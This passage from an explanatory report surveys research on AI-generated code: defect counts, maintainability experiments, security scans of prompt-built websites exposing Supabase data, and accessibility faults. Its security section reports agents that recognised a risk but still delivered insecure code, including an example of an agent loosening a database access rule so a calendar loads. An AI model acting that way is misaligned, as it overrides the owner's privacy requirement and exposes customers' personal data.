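| Per 1,000 lines, leaving out one disputed rule | 62 | 92 |

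The model's code looks more than twice as clean as the programmers' code when issues are counted per function, but its lead shrinks to about a fifth when they are counted per line. The disputed rule accounts for nearly half of all issues in the human code. It flags code that reaches into parts of a program marked as internal, which experienced developers often do on purpose. Without that rule the human code is cleaner, so a single rule can determine whether AI code appears to have fewer bugs or more.

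Code from newer models has the same kinds of defects. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found defects in about two thirds of its answers, though they had chosen those tasks because earlier code for them had many defects.

Finally, exercises measure everything the model produced, including code that a developer would never have accepted into a project. Mao and colleagues think this explains why generated and human code look so alike in real repositories, since developers reject or rework the worst suggestions before anyone can count them. The projects in these studies also have maintainers, some of whom fixed bad code within hours. Their defect rates are probably too optimistic for a bakery owner who accepts the code for a whole online shop unread, because nobody will have filtered it or will be looking for errors such as undefined names.

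## Is generated code harder to maintain?

Working code still has to change, for example when the bakery raises its delivery charge or hands the site to a new developer. Whoever makes the change has to find the right lines, understand them and edit them without breaking anything else. The first randomised experiment to time people on such work found no measurable difference between code written with AI help and without it. Researchers who followed whole projects for months found that the code grew more complex. When agents maintained code that agents had written, the main obstacle was older features that had already stopped working.

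### A second developer takes over

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, run in late 2024 with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 developers, 39 using AI and 37 working without it, added a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions and added another feature without AI. They were randomly assigned to the two kinds of code, so a systematic difference between the groups would point to the code they had inherited.

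The AI users in the first phase had a median time 30.7% shorter than the others. This is weaker evidence than the second phase's results, because the researchers put people who already preferred AI in the AI group, and the two groups differed in experience.

Borg and colleagues also scored each finished program with CodeHealth, which runs from 1 to 10. A file with no detected code smells scores 10, and faults such as deeply nested logic or overcomplicated functions lower the score. The program's score is the average of its files' scores, weighted by file size. Borg works at CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth.

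| Second-phase result | Inherited code written with AI | Inherited code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to add the feature | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 37-minute gap favours the AI code, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The second phase had 75 participants instead of the planned 128, which left about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The result makes a large penalty for AI code unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

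The timings are also rough. About half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers mostly replaced these participants' recorded times with self-reported estimates, to the nearest half hour. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up on difficult code.

The code itself did differ in some ways. Among developers who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the others, though the first group also simplified such functions more often. One first-phase participant who relied heavily on AI added 10,788 lines to the 2,500-line application, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library. That program had the second-highest CodeHealth in its phase because the score is averaged over files and does not penalise size. A new developer would still have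 to learn a program several times larger than the original.

The experiment can't show whether code generated with current tools is harder to maintain. Most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent. RecipeFinder is small, and each solution was changed only once, usually within a few hours. Duplicated logic and awkward structure may cause little trouble on the first change and much more on the twentieth.

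### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked at a longer period in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 that had never adopted it but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file, and most fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

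A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because software tends to grow more complex anyway. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in non-adopters from the change in adopters over the same period. Suppose the adopters' complexity rises from 100 to 150 while that of similar non-adopters rises from 100 to 110:

(150 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 40

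The researchers attribute 40 points of the rise to Cursor, and the other 10 would probably have happened anyway. Since the projects adopted Cursor in different months, the researchers fitted a model to all the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, and compared the predictions with what happened.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor | Statistically significant? |
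|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The gain in speed lasted two months, with commits up 55.4% in the first and 14.5% in the second. After that, neither commits nor lines added showed a significant gain, but the warnings and complexity stayed high.

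Much of the rise in warnings came from growth in the amount of code. Hao He and colleagues ran a further model that tracked code size, development speed and quality month by month. After adjusting for code size, they found that Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. That 9% is a better guide than the unadjusted 41.6% to whether the generated code itself is more tangled.

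In the model, complexity and warnings also slowed later work, but not enough to explain why the gain vanished. Complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. He et al. think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

The method assumes that, without Cursor, the adopters would have developed like the comparison group. Nobody can check this directly, but the two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which supports it. The assumption would fail for teams that adopted Cursor because they were about to start a big new feature. The settings file also shows only that someone tried the tool. But the effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's settings wrote at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused those effects.

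These results do not contradict those of Borg and colleagues. He et al. measured what accumulates over months, but with static analysis rather than by timing people at work. The adopters they studied also used tools from 2024 and early 2025.

### How one feature adds complexity

A change can work and still leave the code worse. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example from CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a team's latest automated software build succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, and Doernenburg, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked an agent to add the same support for GitLab, a rival service.

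CCMenu can send a token, a long string that proves who is asking, when it requests information. Public information needs no token. In Swift, the language of the application, a question mark after a type means that the value may be missing. The agent left the question mark out, so the program would not compile when there was no token to send. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which proposed a fix that worked. Simplified, the code looked like this:

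```swift
// As generated: every request must have a token
func requestProjects(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest

// The agent's fix, wherever the program makes a request
requestProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// Doernenburg's fix, in the function itself
func requestProjects(group: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest
```

The agent's fix sends empty text when there is no token. The program now has two ways to represent a missing token, and code that uses the usual check will treat the empty text as a real token. Every new request also has to repeat the workaround, whereas Doernenburg's fix adds one character in one place.

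An owner who tested the application would see no difference between the two fixes. Doernenburg noticed the difference because of long experience, and found other problems of the same kind. The agent proposed an unneeded cache and could not explain why. In several places it rewrote the logic for building web addresses instead of calling the existing functions, and it left out an option that the tests relied on.

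Doernenburg calls this an anecdote. The token fault came from Windsurf, another code editor with an agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the summer of 2025. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 later needed less prompting and wrote better code. Doernenburg still doesn't consider that code high quality, but now uses Claude Code regularly.

### More copying, less tidying

GitClear, which sells code analytics, has looked for the same habits on a much larger scale. With GitKraken, which sells tools for managing repositories, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the main results:

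- Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose by 81%.
- Moved code, a sign that developers are reorganising code so that they can reuse it, fell by 70%.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year fell by 74%.
- Calls from new code to existing functions fell by 35%.
- Code that hides errors rose by 47%.

The rise in hidden errors is consistent with the swallowed exceptions that Liu and colleagues found, and the duplication is consistent with Doernenburg's account. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, describes ending up with five similar but different versions of the same thing.

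A trend over time cannot show that AI caused the change, because other aspects of software work also changed after 2023. GitClear's figures suggest that AI-assisted commits, which make up about a quarter of all commits, are not the whole explanation. If they had contained no moved code and other commits had stayed as they were in 2023, moved code would have fallen by about 25%, not 70%. AI-assisted commits could account for the rest if they are much larger than other commits, or if many go undetected. Otherwise, people must also have changed how they work.

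He and colleagues did have a comparison group and found no significant rise in duplication. They used SonarQube's stricter definition, which usually requires ten repeated statements, so they would have missed many of the shorter copies that GitClear counted. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies worried about their code are its likely customers. The direction of GitClear's results is believable, but the numbers are poor estimates of AI's effect.

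### Large projects and merged changes

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor's agent to build ten web, mobile and utility applications from scratch, averaging 16,965 lines of code. A person guided the work feature by feature. In manual tests, the applications did 91% of what the researchers had specified. CodeScene found 1,305 design issues in them, and SonarQube found 3,193, not counting 1,612 false alarms that the researchers removed. Duplicated code, overlong functions and poor error handling were among the most common issues.

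The study had no human-written versions to compare these totals with. SonarQube found about 19 issues per 1,000 lines in the Cursor projects. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports SonarQube counts of 11 to 49 per 1,000 lines for three public projects that had grown without much tidying. The comparison is rough, because the programming languages differ and the two teams may have used different rules, but it gives no reason to think the Cursor projects were unusually messy. The two tools used on the Cursor projects also differed in what they counted as a design issue, with only 133 issues in common.

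*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the best evidence against the idea that AI agents leave extra maintenance work. Kraishan collected 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. None of the agents caused more follow-up work per changed line than people did. The share of merged pull requests that were later reverted ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for people.

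Kraishan's measure of follow-up work has a flaw that favours agents. It counts later commits to the one file that a pull request changed most, then divides by the number of lines changed in the whole pull request. With five later commits each, a 50-line pull request scores ten times worse than a 500-line one. Claude Code had the lowest, and so best, score, but its typical pull request was 495 lines long, against 52 for people. The raw commit counts are more convincing, and they were also no higher for most agents than for people, and only slightly higher for Codex.

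A file that rarely changes may be well written, or nobody may have needed to change it yet, and 90 days is a short time for software that may run for years. The data also end in July 2025. They still weaken the claim that agents' code needs constant repair, at least in popular projects where maintainers choose what to merge.

A fairer test would have agents and people do the same work and compare the results over years. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for one. Agents will redo fixes that developers made before 2021, and the researchers will estimate how technical debt would have grown in each version of a project. They have not yet reported results.

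### If agents do the maintenance

Most of this evidence rests on the assumption that a person will have to read the code. Advocates can reply that agents will do the maintenance too, so nobody needs to find the code pleasant to work with. An agent can read 20 files without getting bored, and can change every copy of a duplicated rule if it finds them all.

Trivedi and Schmitt, who work at SonarSource, the maker of SonarQube, tested part of this reply. They prepared clean and messy versions of six programs, with the same behaviour and overall design, and gave Claude Code 33 tasks on each version, repeating every task ten times. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so messiness made no real difference to whether it succeeded.

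Messy code did cost slightly more to work on. On clean code the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. But in 11 of the 27 tasks where the researchers expected cleanliness to matter, the agent read more tokens on the clean version. SonarSource sells a tool for keeping code clean, so its researchers had no commercial reason to want an unchanged pass rate.

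Each task in that experiment was a single change, and the two versions shared the same overall design. Agents may do more damage when they have to build on their own earlier design decisions. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents had to extend their own programs repeatedly. One task starts with a tool for searching Python code, then adds JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs the first version only for Python has to work around that choice later.

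Across 15 models, complexity became more concentrated in a few overcomplicated functions in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5%. No agent completed any of the 36 problems without a failure. The average cost per step more than doubled from the first step to the last. Agents told to write clean code started with better code, but it then got worse at the same rate.

Orlanski and colleagues also found that the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source projects. That comparison is biased against the agents, because the researchers based some of their rules for spotting verbose code on habits they had seen in agents. The decline within each run is stronger evidence, since the same rules applied from start to finish.

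Rising complexity does not prove that the next change will fail. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes fail more often when they build on agent-written code. They removed the bodies of selected functions from real projects, had agents write replacements, and kept only the replacements that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same further change from two starting points, the agent-written replacement and the original human code.

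The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The gap averaged about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Standard measures such as complexity mostly failed to predict which changes would go wrong, and small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. A replacement could pass every test but behave differently in a case the tests did not cover, and the next change could depend on that case.

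*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences, taking 100 series of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had produced so far. The agents could not see the tests.

Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents' completion rate for changes was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. If the features from earlier changes also had to keep working, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. In about two thirds of cases, the agent's own code was failing earlier tests before the new change began. Agents almost never repaired it, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with everything working.

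The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code had passed all its tests. The success rate was 56.6% on the agents' code and 54.3% on the developers' code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were probably the easier cases, since the agent had already succeeded at the earlier changes. Patel and colleagues did find a gap in code that had passed its tests, but they used older models and chose follow-up changes that depended directly on the rewritten functions. Neither team tested Claude Fable 5.2 or other models of late 2026.

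So the advocates' reply is partly right. If an agent is going to maintain the code, untidy structure costs a little extra money, but a feature that has silently stopped working is a more serious problem. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting up a text file, then reused it in the next task and failed. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

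The bakery owner is in much the same position as those agents. After asking for gift vouchers, the owner will check the vouchers but probably not the older features, and the next request will build on whatever is there. A developer hired later will inherit both the broken feature and any tangled code built around it.

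## How secure are websites built by prompting?

Researchers who scanned live websites in 2025 and 2026 found thousands built by prompting that exposed personal data through databases strangers could read. Someone usually complains eventually when a feature silently stops working, but this kind of exposure may go unreported, because the site keeps working for its customers and whoever copies the data has no reason to tell the owner. It is much less clear how these sites compare with hand-coded ones.

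### A hidden button and an open database

Suppose a hairdresser prompts a website builder for a site that takes bookings. The database has a table with each customer's name, phone number and appointment, plus notes such as an allergy to hair dye. Customers should see only their own bookings, and the hairdresser should see everyone's.

On a traditional dynamic site, the browser reaches the database through a program on the server. Many prompt-built sites have little or no such program. As Cornelißen explains in *Lovable-Apps* (2026), apps that keep their data with Supabase, a hosted database service, query the database straight from the visitor's browser. Every visitor receives the same key for these queries, so the key doesn't identify who is making a request.

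The code in the page might contain this:

```js
if (user.role === "owner") {
  show(allBookingsButton);
}
```

On a hairdresser's booking site, for example, code in the visitor's browser can hide the "All bookings" button from everyone but the hairdresser. That code controls only what the page displays, so if the database has no access rule of its own, it will send the whole table of bookings to anyone who requests it.

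| Who is asking | What the page shows | What the database will send without a rule | What it will send with the right rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hairdresser | All bookings | All bookings | All bookings |
| A customer | That customer's bookings | All bookings | That customer's bookings |
| A stranger | No bookings | All bookings | No bookings |

The hairdresser sees only the second column. Logging in as the owner and then as a test customer gives the right result both times, and a browser test like those in Vibe Code Bench would also pass.

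The repair belongs in the database. Supabase supports row-level security, in which the database checks a condition against each row before sending it:

```sql
alter table bookings enable row level security;

create policy "Customers read their own bookings"
on bookings for select
using (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

After the first command, the database sends visitors no rows unless a rule allows it. The rule allows a row only if the logged-in person's ID matches the customer ID in that row. A visitor who isn't logged in has no ID, so no row matches. The hairdresser needs a second rule to see every row, and adding, changing and cancelling bookings need their own rules.

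A rule can also exist but protect nothing, for example if its condition is always true. Automatic scans can easily detect a missing rule but have trouble recognising a wrong one.

Palmer (2025) points out in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that this architecture shifts the security burden to whoever builds the app. A builder who can't read code may not know that the rules exist.

### What scans of live sites found

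*Bad Vibes Code* reports Palmer's March 2025 scan of 1,645 apps made with the app builder Lovable. Of these, 170 had a flaw that gave strangers access to data such as names, email addresses and financial information. Palmer works at Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

Three security firms published scans in 2026. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) describes its scan of sites made with Lovable, Replit and three similar tools. Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) reports UpGuard's scan, and Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* describes the method UpGuard used. Cornelißen reports the scan that Crissy Field, a Hamburg firm, worked on with the newspaper Handelsblatt.

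| Scan | Sites checked | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 Lovable apps | Faulty or missing row-level rules | 170 (10%) |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 prompt-built sites that use Supabase | At least one critical weakness | 173 (16%) |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites that use Supabase, however built | A table that anyone could read | 16,326 (5%) |
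| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable apps that use Supabase | Email addresses in data sent without a login | 7,403 (21%) |

Each scan counted something different, so these percentages can't be read as a trend. Crissy Field warns that its 21% is not a confirmed leak rate, because some of the addresses were public contacts or test data. The firm also found 24,664 apps that sent some database records without a login, but many of those were probably harmless, because databases also hold information meant for the public, such as a bakery's list of cakes.

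Some of the data Crissy Field found was clearly private. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. Other apps exposed over 1,000 records with passport numbers, as well as contracts, invoices and payment data. The researchers didn't download whole databases, so the true amounts may be larger. Their sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and does not represent all Lovable apps.

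UpGuard's 5% is probably too low for the sites it covered. It looked in each database for a table called "users", so it would have missed a site that stored its customers in a table with another name. Of the 16,326 databases it could read, 9,104 held personal data. UpGuard selected sites by their database, not by who wrote the code, so its figures do not distinguish generated sites from hand-coded ones, although it blames apps built by coding agents.

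Symbiotic Security's figure of 98% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any weakness, and about half of the 6,185 weaknesses the firm found were of low severity or purely informational. The 16% with a critical weakness is a more useful figure. All three firms sell security products or services, and Palmer works for a rival, so each had some interest in finding faults.

The academic study *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 1,186 weaknesses in publicly deployed apps. It found at least one weakness in 91.0% of the apps and rated 65.77% of the weaknesses high or critical. Most of the weaknesses involved broken access control, login failures, or injection, in which text from a visitor runs as a command.

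Some data is exposed because of default settings rather than faulty code. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of them. Axios checked several of the apps itself, including one belonging to a shipping company.

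In November 2026 the security firm Claroc found 35,578 apps made with Grok's Build mode that opened without a sign-in. Many were harmless, but *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that others exposed a hospital staff roster and an intensive care patient's clinical briefing. An app with no coding errors would leak in the same way if its owner published it to everyone by mistake.

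### Who is responsible

Lovable holds its customers responsible for the security of the sites they generate. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), INCIBE's public record of Palmer's finding, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports that outsiders could read or alter the databases of generated sites. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. When Handelsblatt confronted Lovable in 2026, the company called the problem industry-wide. Its documentation still makes users responsible for ensuring that an app is secure enough for its purpose.

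This doesn't work well as a safety measure, though it may describe the contract correctly. Lovable sells to people who can't write software, and a hairdresser can't check a rule they have never heard of. Cornelißen notes that if personal data was open to strangers, European data protection law can also require the website's owner to report it within 72 hours of finding out.

### Tests under controlled conditions

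A scan shows how many live sites are insecure, but not how often different models write insecure code when given the same task. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has measured this since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do. Every function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own static analysis tool then checks the result for one of four faults.

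In the spring update, 55% of the results were secure. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), released in July, reported 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%. Nearly all of the code was free of syntax errors, and models specialised for coding did no better than general ones. The July results predate Claude Fable 5.2.

The average hides very large differences between faults, which appear in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026):

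| Fault | What goes wrong | Share of results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | The code uses an outdated method that others can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | Text from a visitor becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from a visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Text from a visitor forges entries in the site's activity records | 12% |

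Models do well where the safe version is a familiar one-line pattern, but badly where the code has to neutralise text from elsewhere. The breakdown is better for comparing faults than for exact rates. The spring method gives each fault the same number of tasks, so the four rates should average close to the headline 56%, but they average 49%. Veracode may have calculated them over different sets of models.

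A bigger limitation for the booking site is that none of the four faults tested is broken access control, the fault that exposes the hairdresser's customers. The models also worked without an agent program to run the code or a person to review it. Many web frameworks neutralise visitors' text automatically, so the 15% for cross-site scripting probably understates how well a complete site would do. Veracode's figures are good evidence that models don't reliably add protections nobody asked for, but they don't estimate how many generated websites are insecure.

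*BaxBench* (2025), an academic benchmark, comes closer to a real site. It has a model write a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark first tests whether the program works as described, then attacks it while it is running, so it counts only weaknesses that someone can exploit and not a checker's false alarms.

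In *BaxBench*, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced correct programs in 62% of tasks. Across all the models, about half of the programs counted as correct could be broken into. Results were worse in less popular frameworks. These models are now old, and newer ones produce working programs much more often. Whether security has improved too matters more today.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* suggests that, as of April 2026, AI coding agents were much better at writing working code than secure code. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, scored 21 combinations of agent and model on realistic programming tasks, for both function and security. The best functional score was 84.9% and the best security score was 24%. With GPT-5.5, the choice of agent affected function much more than security. The model scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security in Cursor, compared with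 62.6% and 22.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The tasks aren't specifically about websites, so the 24% doesn't apply to them directly, but websites built by prompting probably have a similar gap between function and security.

### Two exposures

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said that AI had generated all of its code. wiwi (2026) reports in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* that the security firm Wiz later found a wrongly configured Supabase database that let anyone read and change everything in it, including 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. With those tokens, an outsider could have posted as any agent and rewritten the site's public content, but until that happened the site would have looked normal to visitors.

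In the second case, a user showed on X in April 2026 that they could read other people's projects on Lovable itself, including source code and chats that contained names, email addresses and dates of birth. In its first response, quoted in Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach*, the company said it had not suffered a breach and had only failed to explain what "public" meant.

The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* reports the fuller account Lovable soon gave. Many users had thought a public project meant a public website, not a public chat history. By December 2025, Lovable had made projects and chats private by default. In February 2026, while combining permission rules on its servers, it accidentally made the chats of public projects publicly accessible again. The user who reported the problem said Lovable had then fixed it for new projects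 but not for existing ones. Lovable said outsiders could no longer read the chats.

The cause was an ordinary software error in a change to access rules at a company valued at over $6 billion. Companies with professional developers make these mistakes too.

### Hand-coded sites and WordPress plugins

Broken access control is much older than language models. Programmers have long left out ownership checks, and researchers regularly find serious faults in WordPress plugins, which add features such as bookings to a site. No-code tools can have the same problem. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes a fault in Adalo, a platform for building apps without code, that let any logged-in user retrieve the full user data of any Adalo app. The fault affected more than a million apps, and their creators could do nothing to prevent it.

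The scans don't show that prompting made these sites less secure, because Crissy Field and Symbiotic Security scanned only prompt-built sites and UpGuard did not sort its sites by how they were built. The closest comparisons are the studies of open-source code by Mao and colleagues and by Xia and Miller. They disagree on security, and both relied on automated analysis, which often fails to detect missing access rules. A better test would have testers attack three versions of the same booking site, one built by freelancers, one with a WordPress booking plugin and one with a prompt-based builder.

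Even if the three had the same number of faults, the faults might not last equally long. A fault in a popular plugin exposes many sites at once, but the plugin's developer can send them all a fix in one update. A faulty rule in a prompt-built site belongs to that site alone, so its owner has to find and repair it. However, attackers who learn of a plugin's fault can look for every site that uses the plugin, and some owners never install updates.

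The problem also doesn't affect every site. A static page listing the hairdresser's prices and opening hours has no customer database to expose, whoever wrote it. Using another company's booking service would keep customer records out of the generated code, but the hairdresser would then depend on that company's security.

### Asking for security and scanning for it

Asking the model for secure code helps, but not enough. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found that better prompts and better agent programs reduced the risk to some extent but did not remove it. Agents often recognised a security risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

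The researchers traced the weaknesses to three kinds of defect. In the booking site, they might look like this:

- **Memory.** The hairdresser says at the start that bookings are private. Weeks later the agent adds a table for text message reminders, with the same phone numbers in it, and gives it no rule.
- **Objective.** A strict rule stops the calendar from loading. The agent's task is to make the calendar load, so it loosens the rule.
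- **Knowledge.** The agent never recognises that the bookings need a rule at all.

A reminder in the prompt should help most with the third. It helps less with the second, because the agent already knows about the risk but prioritizes getting the calendar to work.

Security requirements also make code more complex and somewhat less correct, according to the leaderboard page of BaxBench, which runs its tasks with three prompts that contain different amounts of security advice. A stricter program has more ways to reject a legitimate customer, an error that Tran and colleagues also saw in Vibe Code Bench.

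Reasoning before answering seems to help a little. In Veracode's July results, models that reason step by step first passed 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the others.

Builders now also scan the sites they generate. Lovable added a security scanner after Palmer's finding, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right, and so gave users "a false sense of security". By November 2026 Lovable had two scans. A quick one runs automatically when the owner publishes and looks for missing rules, among other things. A deeper one runs only if the owner starts it. Lovable says the scans don't guarantee security. Neither Lovable nor its critics have reported how often apps are exposed with and without the scans, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A scan also can't determine whether the hairdresser's assistant should see customers' phone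 numbers unless someone has written that down.

Changing the defaults may do more. According to Abbi Labs, Supabase stopped making new tables available to browsers automatically on 30 October 2026. If the agent now forgets to set permissions on the bookings table, the calendar stays empty and the hairdresser notices at once. Under the old default, forgetting could leave the table open to everyone while the calendar looked fine. The agent can still open the table too widely when the hairdresser complains, so the row-level rules still have to be right.

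Tables that already existed keep their old settings, so their owners have to check them. Clicking through the pages won't show whether a table is open. Cornelißen recommends using the Security Advisor in Supabase's dashboard, which lists open tables, and then testing with an account that should have no access.

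## Are generated websites accessible, fast and distinctive?

Neither coding agents nor people reliably produce accessible websites. In 2026, researchers found accessibility faults in all 90 of the generated sites they tested, and about 96% of the web's most popular home pages also had them. An owner who sees well and uses a mouse will probably miss these faults. It is also hard for an owner to notice that generated sites look alike without comparing many of them.

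### What an accessible page needs

Some WCAG rules are exact. The contrast rule compares the luminance of the text and its background, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

contrast ratio = (lighter + 0.05) ÷ (darker + 0.05)

Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 against its background. Black on white has the maximum ratio, 21. If the bakery shows its opening hours in the grey #999999 on white, the ratio is about 2.85, and a customer with weak eyesight may not be able to read them. The darker grey #767676 passes, at 4.54.

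Other requirements concern the code behind the page:

```html
<!-- Looks right, but works only for people who see it and use a mouse -->
<span>Phone number</span>
<input type="tel">
<div onclick="placeOrder()">Order cake</div>

<!-- Can look identical, and works for everyone -->
<label for="phone">Phone number</label>
<input type="tel" id="phone">
<button onclick="placeOrder()">Order cake</button>
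```

A screen reader reads a page aloud from its code rather than from the picture on the screen. In the first version, it announces a text field without saying what the field is for. People who cannot use a mouse move through a page with the Tab key, which skips the `div`, so they cannot place an order. Developers can also add ARIA attributes, which give screen readers names and roles for parts of a page. These attributes can override the visible text, so a wrong one can be worse than none.

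Automated checkers easily find low contrast and missing labels, but they cannot detect an inaccurate description of a photograph or steps of an order that make no sense when read aloud. HTTP Archive, which crawls 17 million sites a month, cites a GOV.UK comparison in which every common tool found less than half of the accessibility errors, so a page that passes may still be unusable.

### Ninety generated sites

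In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had agents build three sites: a course catalogue, a meal planner, and a travel journal with charts. They combined three agent programs (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) and varied how much the models reasoned. The prompts described the features in 225 to 680 words.

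Many faults appear only after a visitor opens a menu or fills in a form, so the researchers used a script to work through each site's main tasks and save the state of the page at several points. Three checkers examined every saved state.

None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. The sites had an average of 80.43 elements with accessibility faults, from 2 on the best site to 425 on the worst. Yet 80 of the sites passed every functional test.

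| Problem | Sites affected, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 90 |
| Controls without a proper name or role in the code | 58 |
| Structure that is visible on screen but missing from the code | 37 |
| Visible label that differs from the name in the code | 36 |
| Parts that a keyboard cannot operate | 22 |

Mismatched labels mainly affect people who control a computer by voice. On one catalogue site, a button displayed the site's name and slogan, but its name in the code was "Go to course catalog". A visitor who spoke the words on the screen might get no response.

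The researchers also scored each site out of 100. They averaged the percentage of elements with a fault and the percentage of checkable WCAG rules that the site broke, then subtracted the result from 100. The mean score was 88.33, but a site can score high and still have a serious fault. For example, if a shop has 1,000 elements, the checkers cover 40 rules, and the only fault is an unlabelled payment button, the shop would score 98.7 even though a blind customer might be unable to pay.

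Three blind testers tried one site from each project, all chosen from the top quarter by score. Each tester reported 5 to 10 problems on the meal planner but 2 or 3 on the travel journal, even though the checkers had found more faulty elements on the journal (25, against 15). This is probably partly because low contrast, the most common detected fault, doesn't affect someone who uses a screen reader. The number of detected faults is therefore not a reliable measure of how hard a site is for a particular person to use.

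Scores depended on the model, with Sonnet 5 averaging 92.85 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77, but the agent program and the amount of reasoning made no significant difference. Agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but none of the 90 runs included an accessibility check. Newer models have since replaced some of the models tested and may score higher.

### Adding an accessibility check

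Huq and colleagues then tested two Skills by having the agents rebuild 24 of the sites with each. Skills are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. One of the two covered accessibility in general, and the other supplied scripts for checking contrast.

| Average across 24 matched sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
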